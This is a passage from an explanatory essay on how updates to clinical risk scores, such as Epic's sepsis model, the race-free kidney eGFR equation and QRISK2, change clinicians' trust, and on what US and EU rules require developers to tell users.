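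### Better on average

All four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues had used the first version for alerts and replaced it with a locally trained second version. They kept the old version running in the background, so the researchers could compare both on the same 227,091 hospital encounters. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the old version's from 0.65 to 0.84. At the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version.

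The new version also ranked patients well over a whole stay in other evaluations. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested it at Mass General Brigham with its scores hidden from clinicians. They also cite a 2025 study by Currey and Tarabichi in MetroHealth's emergency department, where the AUROC was 0.90 for the new version and 0.77 for the old. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the version without local training at Tufts Medicine. All the figures in the table use the Sepsis-3 definition.

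| Evaluation of version 2 | Trained locally | AUROC over a stay | Flagged patients who had sepsis, with about 60% of cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, four systems | Yes | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | Yes | 0.89 | 20% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | No | 0.86 | 14.5% |

The last column still means about three to seven false alarms for every patient correctly flagged, and the ratio clinicians experience may be worse. The usual method checks whether each patient's highest score was high enough to trigger an alert, but clinicians receive alerts one at a time. When Tuttle and colleagues assessed each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62, and there were about 24 false alerts for each true one. Many hospitals silence further alerts for eight hours after the first, so an early false alarm could silence a later true alert.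 Applying this rule lowered the AUROC to 0.53.

The new version seems to depend much less than the old one on what doctors have already done. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. Dutta and colleagues found no drop in AUROC for Sepsis-3 when they excluded predictions made after orders for blood cultures or antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate order. A doctor who had learned from the old version to expect alerts only about what they already knew would now be wrong more often.

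These results don't show how compatible the update was. In the MetroHealth emergency department, the AUROC rose from 0.77 to 0.90, but the new version could have preserved anywhere from 87% to 100% of the old one's correct orderings. Two models that each catch 60% of cases can also miss different patients. Wong and colleagues had both scores for every patient, so they could have counted the sepsis cases that the old version caught and the new one missed, but they reported only overall performance. They also excluded the patients in the new version's blind spot from the results for both models, and some of the new misses may be among those patients.

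### Did the distrust carry over?

What clinicians heard about the change depended on their hospital. Epic publicly explained the new definition and the reasons for it, and its customers could read a full description of the model, but the evaluations don't record what those customers told their staff. In the four systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the model that triggered the alerts was the only part of the workflow that changed, so a nurse who hadn't heard about the replacement would have had little reason to suspect it.

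The old version had earned a bad reputation. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory* describes so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off. Nobody has measured whether those doctors responded differently to the second version, and there are reasons to expect either result. People in laboratory experiments were slow to regain trust in a system after using a bad version of it. But users of another sepsis tool, TREWS, liked it partly because the alert it replaced had been so irritating.

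Distrust could last because the improvement is hard to see. Suppose a hospital keeps catching 60% of sepsis cases, and the share of flagged patients who have sepsis rises from 10% to 20%. Four out of five alerts would still be false alarms. If the hospital instead lowers the threshold to catch more cases, the alerts may be right no more often than before. At Mass General Brigham, a threshold of 9 would have caught 82% of sepsis cases, and 11.4% of the patients flagged would have had sepsis, about the same as for the first version at Michigan. Sepsis was rarer at Mass General Brigham, which lowers that figure. Most of the benefit would go to patients whom the old version would have missed, and clinicians rarely learn about misses.

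Public discussion of the product clearly still reflects the old version's reputation. When the meta-analysis appeared, an Epic spokesperson told TechTarget that most of the studies concerned first-generation models (*Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*). But in August 2025, 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the second version, and more than 100 still used the first. A doctor who changes jobs may encounter either version under nearly the same name, and what she learned from one could mislead her about the other.

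### A replacement at two emergency departments

Harris Health, the public health system of Harris County, Texas, provides a real comparison between an old alert and a new one. On 4 December 2022 it introduced the first version of Epic's sepsis model at its two hospitals, a few months after Epic released the second version. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) describes an alert that interrupted doctors and nurses when they opened the record of a patient with a score of at least 6.

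In 2023 the alert appeared in 7,183 of 145,885 emergency encounters, and sepsis followed within six hours in 550 of them, or about one in 13. The alert caught only 14.7% of sepsis cases within that window. The median warning time was zero minutes, and half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun.

A study published in November 2025 compared Epic's proprietary model with the simple rule-based alert it replaced, using data from 881,201 patients at the same two departments. The two had similar sensitivities, 14.25% and 15.6%, and time to antibiotics did not differ significantly.

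The change may still have disrupted clinicians, because the two alerts could have similar sensitivity and still catch different patients. If each catches about 15% of patients with sepsis, and being caught by one is unrelated to being caught by the other, only about 2% of these patients would trigger both. Staff who had learned which patients the old rule tended to flag might have had to learn this afresh for the new one.

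Time to antibiotics is also a poor measure of trust when the alert misses so many cases. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 patients with sepsis trigger an alert in time, and that acting on an alert brings antibiotics forward by an hour. The average patient would get antibiotics 3.6 minutes sooner if clinicians acted on 40% of these alerts, and 7.2 minutes sooner if they acted on 80%. Even if reliance doubled or halved between these rates, the average would change by less than four minutes.

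Even a large change in treatment times would be hard to interpret. A better alert could produce the same average treatment time as a worse one if staff trusted it less. Treatment times also depend on staffing, crowding and the mix of patients, which can all change from year to year. The alert may also influence which patients are counted as having sepsis. Ostermayer and colleagues required orders for both a blood culture and antibiotics, and they acknowledge that the alert may have encouraged such orders.

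Before-and-after studies can also overstate a benefit. Dutta and colleagues discuss a study by Cull and colleagues in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after the introduction of an alert based on Epic's model. The study identified sepsis from billing codes, and a hospital that is paying more attention to sepsis may diagnose milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if no patient did better.

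Introducing a new model on some wards before others would help separate its effects from those of other changes in the hospital. But it wouldn't separate the effect of clinicians' trust from the effect of the model's accuracy, since both would change on the same day. To do that, researchers would have to keep the model the same and vary what clinicians know or believe about it.

### The kidney equation: a change everyone could read about

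Doctors use a patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. This estimate, the eGFR, isn't a risk score, but clinicians apply thresholds to it as they do to risk scores. A value below 60 that lasts for three months indicates chronic kidney disease. A widely used equation from 2009 multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. In September 2021, a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended that all American laboratories adopt a new equation that didn't use race.

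Because both equations are public, anyone can work out how the change affects a given patient. For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine level of 1.4 mg/dL, the old equation gives 63 if he is Black and 54 if he isn't, and the new one gives 58 either way. The Black patient's result drops below 60, although his kidneys haven't changed.

The new equation also changed the direction of the error for Black patients. Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* and compared both versions with direct measurements. The old equation overestimated kidney function in Black participants by a median of 3.7 units, while the new one underestimated it by 3.6. For other participants, the median overestimate grew from 0.5 to 3.9 units. A doctor who had learned to adjust a Black patient's result down by a few units would now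 need to adjust it up instead.

Doctors at one large health system seem to have changed little in response. *Algorithmic Changes Are Not Enough* (Cusick, Chertow and colleagues, 2024) studied 547,194 adults at Stanford Health Care. After the switch, there were 34 referrals to kidney specialists per 10,000 Black patients each quarter (95% confidence interval 29 to 39), compared with an estimated 38 (28 to 53) if the old equation had stayed in use. Perhaps few patients crossed a threshold that mattered for referral, or doctors were already relying on other information, such as whether a patient's results were getting worse.

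The change had a clearer effect where an institution required action. The American transplant network told hospitals to find Black patients who had qualified late for the kidney waiting list because of the old equation, and to credit them with the lost time. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that more than 14,300 patients had been credited with an average of two years. These corrections didn't depend on how any doctor understood the score, because the rule specified what to do.

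### QRISK2: a fault nobody saw

QRISK2 estimates a person's chance of having a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. English GPs use these estimates to decide whom to offer statins, and since 2014 the national guideline has set the threshold at 10%. In May 2016 the British medicines regulator, the MHRA, disclosed a fault in the QRISK2 calculator within SystmOne, a record system used by roughly a third of English practices. The software had been applying the published formula incorrectly for some patients, reportedly since 2009, though the formula itself was sound.

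Some patients' risks came out too high and others' too low, so some may have taken statins they didn't need and others may have gone without statins they needed. The regulator said that the risk to patients was low and that a limited number were affected. It informed GPs, who were to contact patients if necessary. GPs had presumably kept using the scores as usual until then.

GPs could hardly have found the fault from their patients' outcomes. If 100 patients had a displayed risk of 12% and a true risk of 8%, a GP would see about eight heart attacks and strokes over ten years instead of the expected twelve. Chance could easily produce that gap, and statins would confuse matters further by preventing some of these events. A GP might have caught an individual error by noticing that the score didn't fit a patient's smoking or blood pressure, but only if she checked the score, which was meant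 to save her from working out the risk herself.

Clinicians could find out that the kidney equation had changed, by how much and for which patients. For years they knew none of this about QRISK2, so their expectations matched the published formula but not their software. Yet the public announcement about the kidney equation didn't noticeably change referrals at Stanford. Telling clinicians about a change lets them adjust, but they may not do so, or may not need to.

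### The same model with different patients

A score can also start behaving differently when neither the model nor the software has changed. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused Epic's sepsis alerts because nurses had said there were too many. To check the nurses' impression against data, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, using a threshold of 6 throughout, in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*.

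Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case, 9% of patients triggered an alert each day (953 of 10,159). Three weeks after it, 21% did (1,363 of 6,634). Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so healthier patients were missing from the wards. If this had been the only change, 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would have raised the share to about 14%. The rest of the rise came from a 43% increase in the number of alerts.

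The nurses were therefore right that alerts had increased, but the increase doesn't show that the model had become less accurate. The patients were sicker, and the researchers didn't check how many of the alerts were correct. Kamran and colleagues cite other work in which Epic's model ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19, although it raised alerts at very different rates for the two groups. Many hospitals had also built their response to an alert around bacterial infections, so even a correct warning about a COVID-19 patient could prompt the wrong treatment.

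This case shows that staff can notice an unannounced change, at least when the share of patients who trigger alerts more than doubles within weeks. The QRISK2 errors gave GPs no such signal, because they were spread over many practices and caused no sudden increase in workload. An update that moved a few errors from one group of patients to another would probably be hard to notice too.

### The missing measurement

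These records contain AUROCs, alert counts, treatment times and referral rates, but none of them measures what clinicians expected of a score before and after it changed. When behaviour stays the same, as it did at Stanford, we can't tell whether clinicians adjusted successfully, never relied on the score much, or didn't notice the change.

A hospital replacing a model could collect the missing information with fairly little effort. Before the change, it could show clinicians some past cases and ask them to predict whether the score would be right, then repeat this a few months later with similar cases. If it kept the old model running in the background, as the four Epic customers did, it could also identify the patients for whom only one version raises an alert. Slow treatment of patients whom only the old version flags would suggest that staff still assumed a patient without an alert was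 at low risk. If clinicians instead distrusted the alerts, they would at first dismiss the new version's correct alerts about as often as the old version's, then less often as they gained experience with it.

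## What clinicians are told when a model changes

English GPs used a faulty QRISK2 calculator for years without knowing it. A developer planning an update, by contrast, knows in advance that the score will change and can warn its users, though deciding what to tell them is harder.

### Why an update is hard to explain

In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, the philosopher Joshua Hatherley describes a problem he calls update opacity. It occurs when experts can't say why the current version of a model gives a different output from the previous version for the same inputs.

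Hatherley imagines a doctor who enters a patient's details into a diagnostic model and accepts its diagnosis. After the developer updates the model, she sees a second patient who matches the first in every relevant way, and the model gives a completely different diagnosis. She can't assume that the new answer is better. She might trust it if she knew that the developer had corrected a coding error, but might not if she knew that the model had picked up a quirk in last year's records. But a neural network can contain millions of weights, and some of the change may come only from randomness in training, so it may be impossible to tell her why the diagnosis changed.

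Hatherley expects users in this position to take longer to correct their mental models, and to make avoidable mistakes in the meantime. Some may defer to the new version because they are tired or assume the latest version must be the best.

Software that explains single predictions doesn't show clinicians how a model has changed, because it describes only the version in use. If it highlights a fast heart rate as the main reason for a sepsis warning, the doctor still can't tell whether heart rate counted for less in the previous version, or whether that version would have warned her at all. These explanations are also usually approximations, so they can make a wrong prediction look reasonable.

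Some philosophers hold that a user is justified in believing the output of any demonstrably reliable system, so the doctor might not need reasons if tests show that the new version is more reliable. Hatherley answers that reliability depends on which patients one counts. In Bansal's readmission story, the new model is more reliable for patients in general but less reliable for elderly ones, and the doctor is treating an elderly patient.

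That answer seems right, but it also weakens the case for explanations. This doctor lacks the error rate for elderly patients, and she could use that figure without understanding why it had changed. Update opacity is about why a model changed, but most of the harm comes from not knowing where it now fails.

Hatherley also considers the objection that this is a double standard. Specialists change their minds without telling colleagues, and committees revise treatment guidelines for reasons many doctors never learn. He accepts that these changes can cause trouble too. During the COVID-19 pandemic, hospital staff became confused and distrustful because advice on protective equipment kept changing. But a doctor can ask a specialist why her advice has changed, and a specialist affects far fewer patients than a widely used model. The comparison with guidelines is harder to dismiss, because a doctor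 at the bedside can't get an explanation from a guideline either. The difference is probably that a doctor can read the old and new guidelines and see what changed, as anyone could with the kidney equation.

### Deciding which changes matter

In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) shift the emphasis from explanation to access. They hold that a user can "say why" a model changed if she understands enough to recognise the difference and act on it sensibly, even if she can't describe the mechanism. This brings the concept much closer to what the readmission doctor needs.

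It also means that update opacity can have ordinary causes. The developer may have kept no usable record of what changed. If there is a record, it may be in a technical document that a doctor can't find during an emergency, or it may be too detailed or too abstract for her to use.

Ferrario and Hatherley argue that telling users about every change would overload them, while telling them nothing would undermine their reasons for relying on the system. They propose a threshold. The developer keeps a profile of measurements, such as accuracy and stability, and works out how far the profile has moved since the system went live:

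tell users if distance (profile at launch, profile now) > threshold

The simplest distance is the sum of the absolute changes in each measurement. The threshold is for updates that leave the system acceptable but might still surprise users. If the system falls below its required standard, the developer has to do more than inform people, such as restore the old version.

Whether the rule works depends heavily on what the profile contains. Suppose that 400 of the readmission doctor's 1,000 patients are elderly, and that the developer sets the threshold at 10 percentage points. If the profile contains only overall accuracy, which rises from 95% to 98%, the distance is 3 points and she gets no notice. If it lists the two age groups separately, accuracy falls from 100% to 95% for elderly patients and rises from 91.7% to 100% for younger ones. These changes add up to a distance of 13.3 points,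 so she gets a notice. The developer has to think of age before the update, a difficulty that compatibility scores share.

Comparing each version with the one at launch also causes problems. Suppose staff are notified only when accuracy differs from the launch figure by more than 5 points, and accuracy for elderly patients is 90% at launch, 94% after the first update and 86% after the second. Both updates are within 4 points of the launch figure, so staff are not told about the 8-point fall between them. Once accuracy is more than 5 points from the launch figure, every later update that keeps it outside that range triggers a notice, even if the update changes almost nothing. Comparison with the launch version does detect small changes that add up over many updates, so a developer would do best to compare each version with both the launch version and the previous one.

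Ferrario and Hatherley illustrate the idea with an imaginary system that advises emergency doctors whether to treat a stroke patient, transfer the patient to a specialist centre, or wait and reassess. After eight months, the developer retrains it because a software upgrade has altered the hospital's CT scans. Overall performance improves slightly, but the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients. The software displays a banner reading "Transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from previous behaviour." Doctors can tap it to see which recommendations have changed and in which direction. Managers get a fuller summary, and auditors get the complete technical record.

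The banner is much more useful than a general announcement because it specifies a group of patients and a decision. But "may differ" could mean more transfers or fewer, and a doctor with minutes to act may not tap to read the rest. A few more words would be enough to say that transfers are now more frequent.

The proposal is also meant to establish who knew what. In the example, four days after an update she hasn't heard about, a junior doctor wrongly keeps a patient under observation. The developer can show that the system met its standards, and the hospital can show that it trained staff at launch, but neither can show that she knew about the change. Ferrario and Hatherley want users or their organisations to acknowledge each notice, and suggest that decisions after that are made under conditions of appropriate reliance. This goes too far, because a click shows only that someone closed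 a message. If hospitals treated it as proof of understanding, the main effect might be to shift blame onto the junior doctor.

### What each remedy could do

Software could go further than a banner and explain how the two versions differ for a given patient. For a simple linear model, the explanation is easy to produce and exact. When Siddappa and colleagues added laboratory results to their emergency department model, the weight on age fell from 0.55 to 0.41. The software could show a doctor that a patient two standard deviations older than average has lost 0.28 points because age now counts for less. For a neural network, the software could only approximate the difference, and Hatherley worries that such an explanation would reassure people without being true. He also notes that researchers had done little to develop such explanations.

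Even with the exact version, the doctor knows that age counts for less but not whether it should. No one could have seen from the weights that the new list would leave out nearly all of the untested patients who needed admission. Simpler models would make the change visible, but someone would still have to work out its effects. This is a reason to doubt that they would be enough, although Hatherley concludes that they may often be the best choice until better remedies exist.

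Developers can instead describe the model as a whole in a model card, a short document that gives the model's test results in different groups and conditions. Hatherley points out that developers often neglect to revise such documents, and that the comparisons in them tend to be too broad to help with a particular patient. He suggests an update card, which would list changes in the model's performance, the make-up of its training data, its known biases and its error boundary. The card could also show whether the model now diagnoses a condition more liberally or more cautiously than before.

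Hatherley doubts that update cards would help much, because they describe a model's general characteristics and don't explain how its reasoning changed. But a doctor can act on a general characteristic. One sentence saying that the new version often ranks patients too low until their blood results arrive would have been more useful to an emergency doctor than an explanation of any single score. His practical objections are stronger. A developer who updates a model every other day can't write a useful card each time, and a long card gives clinicians more to read when they already have too much.

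Release notes describe how a model differs from its previous version, so they are of little use to someone who never used that version. A doctor who joins the hospital a month after the update needs to know how the current model behaves. One who arrives from a hospital with a different version of the same product needs a comparison between that version and the current one, which no release note contains.

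Training could reach such people and include practice. A hospital might show staff twenty past patients whom the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, ask them what they would do, and then reveal the outcomes. The student experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that revealing the answers would be essential. But a 15-minute session for each of the 1,965 clinicians who used TREWS would take about 490 hours of staff time per update. That could be reasonable if the model is replaced every few years, but it is hardly feasible if the model is retrained monthly. The developer could also reduce how much clinicians have to learn by making the update more compatible with the old model, though the update would then correct fewer of the old errors.

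Before any of this, the hospital can run the new model alongside the old one, recording both scores but showing staff only the old one. This is the best way to work out what to put in a notice, because it shows which local patients only one version flags. An individual doctor could never collect this information. At the rate Siddappa and colleagues found, a department with 200 visits a day would record about 33 untested patients a month who needed admission but had dropped off the list, enough to see what they had in common. The trial run can also reveal faults in the data feed, as CHARTwatch's did with the new troponin test.

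A hidden trial can't show how clinicians will react, since none of them sees the new score. It also favours the old model, because when the old alert helps to save a patient, the new model's flag for that patient counts as a false alarm.

We mostly have to guess how well any of these notices or explanations would work. Ferrario and Hatherley leave tests of different notices to future work. Wang and Yin told their participants about an update but kept the advice the same, so nobody had new errors to avoid. Jones and colleagues found that students followed a bad adviser despite a general warning to think critically, which is a reason to expect little from telling clinicians only that a model has changed. That finding doesn't show whether a specific message about patients over 75 would work.

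### What the rules require in the United States

American manufacturers of medical devices normally need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they make a significant change. With the original application, they can submit a predetermined change control plan that describes the changes they intend to make, how they will test them and what risks they expect. If the FDA authorises the plan, they can make those changes, such as retraining a model, without applying again.

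The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what such a plan should contain, and the agency issued a further version in August 2025. In the 2024 version, the FDA recommends that a device's labelling, including its instructions, tell users that the device has a plan and that updates may alter its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the labelling should describe the change and the device's current performance. Manufacturers should also explain how they will tell users about differences in performance and about known problems the update addresses. They should test each new version against both the original and the most recent previous version, which would close one of the gaps in the threshold rule.

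These recommendations aren't binding, although the FDA has legal power to require labelling that people need to use a changing device safely. Some of the most useful protections for a clinician appear only in a list of questions for manufacturers to consider, and the FDA doesn't say that the answer to any of them has to be yes. The questions include whether the version number will appear when someone reviews an output, and whether users can read the new labelling before they install an update, or refuse the update. They also include whether the manufacturer will rerun earlier patients' data and tell users if the results differ in ways that matter, and whether there will be a plan for returning to the old version.

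A notice to "users" may not reach clinicians at the bedside. A manufacturer might update the instructions and write to the hospital's technical staff without a nurse learning of the change. The FDA also advises against describing a modification in the labelling before the available version includes it, since that could confuse people. Advance warning would therefore have to come another way, such as through training.

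In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer follows a plan to retrain an intensive-care alarm so that it gives fewer false alarms. The manufacturer confirms that the alarm's sensitivity has stayed within an agreed margin, updates the labelling and informs users, and doesn't need to submit a new application. But comparing overall sensitivity wouldn't show the manufacturer or the nurses whether the alarm now catches different patients.

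These recommendations apply only to software that counts as a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which tools do. Congress has excluded software that supports professionals' judgement and lets them review the basis for its advice, unless it analyses medical images or certain signals. The FDA considers that professionals can't do this review in an emergency, so it still treats tools for urgent decisions as devices.

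| Example in the FDA's guidance | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Alert for a life-threatening condition such as sepsis | Device |
| Alert for deterioration from hourly pulse and oxygen readings | Device |
| Prediction of hospitalisation for heart failure | Device |
| Risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | Device |
| Risk of future cardiovascular events, from blood pressure, smoking, weight and a blood test | FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules |
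| Risk of death or complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules |

A ten-year heart risk score like QRISK2 would probably belong with the last two. Such scores can therefore be updated without an FDA-approved plan, even though their errors are particularly hard for doctors to notice because outcomes take years to appear. The examples don't include general readmission scores, and their status is unclear. In 2022 the FDA said that software giving a risk score for a specific disease or condition would fail one of the tests for exclusion, but it deleted this statement in 2026, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*.

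Separate rules cover electronic record systems. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a certification programme for these systems, and certified systems support care at more than 96% of American hospitals, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*. ONC (2024) set new requirements for predictive tools in this software. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that since January 2025 the software has had to make 31 facts about each tool available to users, including who built it, what data it was trained on, how well it performs, its known limits, and how the developer will maintain and monitor it.

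Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that the requirement applied only to tools that a developer supplied as part of certified software. It did not cover models that hospitals built themselves. Making information available is also a weak form of notice. A doctor could look up a sepsis model's performance, but she would need a reason to do so on the day the model changed.

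ONC has decided to remove this requirement. In December 2025 it proposed cutting 34 of its 60 certification criteria, but the final rule of 26 October 2026 cuts 14 and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). The final rule still removes these "model cards" (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ONC, 2026), takes effect on 27 December 2026, 60 days after its publication on 28 October, with some parts following on 1 January 2027.

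Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* notes that ONC, in proposing to remove the model card requirement, argued that the cards had no demonstrated clinical utility. That may be a fair description of the evidence, but the requirement had been in force for less than a year at that point. It is also unclear whether bedside staff were the right people to study. A hospital's technical team could have used the cards to compare versions and decide what to tell everyone else, and a study of whether doctors opened the cards could easily miss that benefit.

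### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements before selling it, and must assess it again after any "substantial modification". As Ferrario and Hatherley summarise the Act, a change is a substantial modification if it alters the system's intended purpose, or if it affects compliance and the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment. Retraining that the provider planned, assessed and documented from the start doesn't count as a substantial modification.

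Providers of high-risk systems must also supply instructions to the organisation that uses them and monitor performance after sale. But a planned update can change what a doctor should expect of a score without counting as a substantial modification, and Ferrario and Hatherley find that the Act doesn't settle how she should learn of the change. They developed their threshold largely to address this problem.

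These duties are not yet in force. An amendment has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

The table shows who would learn of an ordinary retraining under each set of rules.

| Rules | Regulator | Hospital | Clinician at the bedside | Scores outside the rules |
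|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change plans | Reviews planned changes in advance | Should get updated labelling | Should hear as a "user", by a method the manufacturer chooses | Scores that aren't devices, and those for which the FDA doesn't enforce its rules |
| ONC certification, until the repeal takes effect | Requires facts about each tool | Can look them up | Can look them up | Tools from outside the certified software |
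| ONC certification, after the repeal | No longer requires these facts | No required model card | No required model card | All predictive tools, as far as model cards are concerned |
| EU AI Act, once in force | Involved mainly if the change is a substantial modification | Gets instructions for use | No set form of notice | Systems that aren't high-risk |

### Should clinicians hear about every update?

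The best argument for telling clinicians about every update is that they are responsible for the decision and can't protect themselves against a change they don't know about. People are poor at noticing changes on their own, as the photograph searches by Mohanty and colleagues showed. A developer may also not know which changes matter on a particular ward. A nurse who relies on a score for patients with chronic lung disease could recognise the importance of a change that looked minor to an engineer. And if the developer chooses which updates to announce, it has an incentive to leave out embarrassing ones.

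But a notice can also be irrelevant to the clinician who receives it. A clinician who uses five scores, each updated monthly, would get 60 notices a year. If six of them required her to change what she does, the other 54 would be irrelevant to her. Only about one in ten alerts from Epic's first sepsis model were right, and many doctors ignored them. A vague notice could also do harm, since people who assume that newer versions are better might trust the score more when they should be checking it.

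These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because a hospital can record every update without interrupting anyone. It could show the model's version and date beside the score and keep a log that any clinician can open. A nurse who suspected that the model had changed could then check, and a developer would find it harder to hide an update. The hospital would send direct messages only about changes that should alter someone's behaviour, and each message would say which patients are concerned and what to do differently.

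The hospital is better placed than its clinicians to find those changes, because it can compare both versions on thousands of patients and ask staff where they rely on the score. It can also act without relying on anyone to remember the change, by adjusting the alert threshold, delaying the update or adding a routine check for a group that the new model handles badly. The correction of kidney waiting times worked this way.

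Many hospitals would struggle with this. Some don't monitor the models they already have, and a small hospital may have nobody who can compare two versions. The company that supplies the model could do much of the work once for all its customers, although locally trained models would still need local checks. The hospital would still have to know that a new version is coming and have access to both versions' scores. Once ONC's repeal takes effect, whether it gets these for a tool the FDA doesn't oversee will depend largely on its contract.
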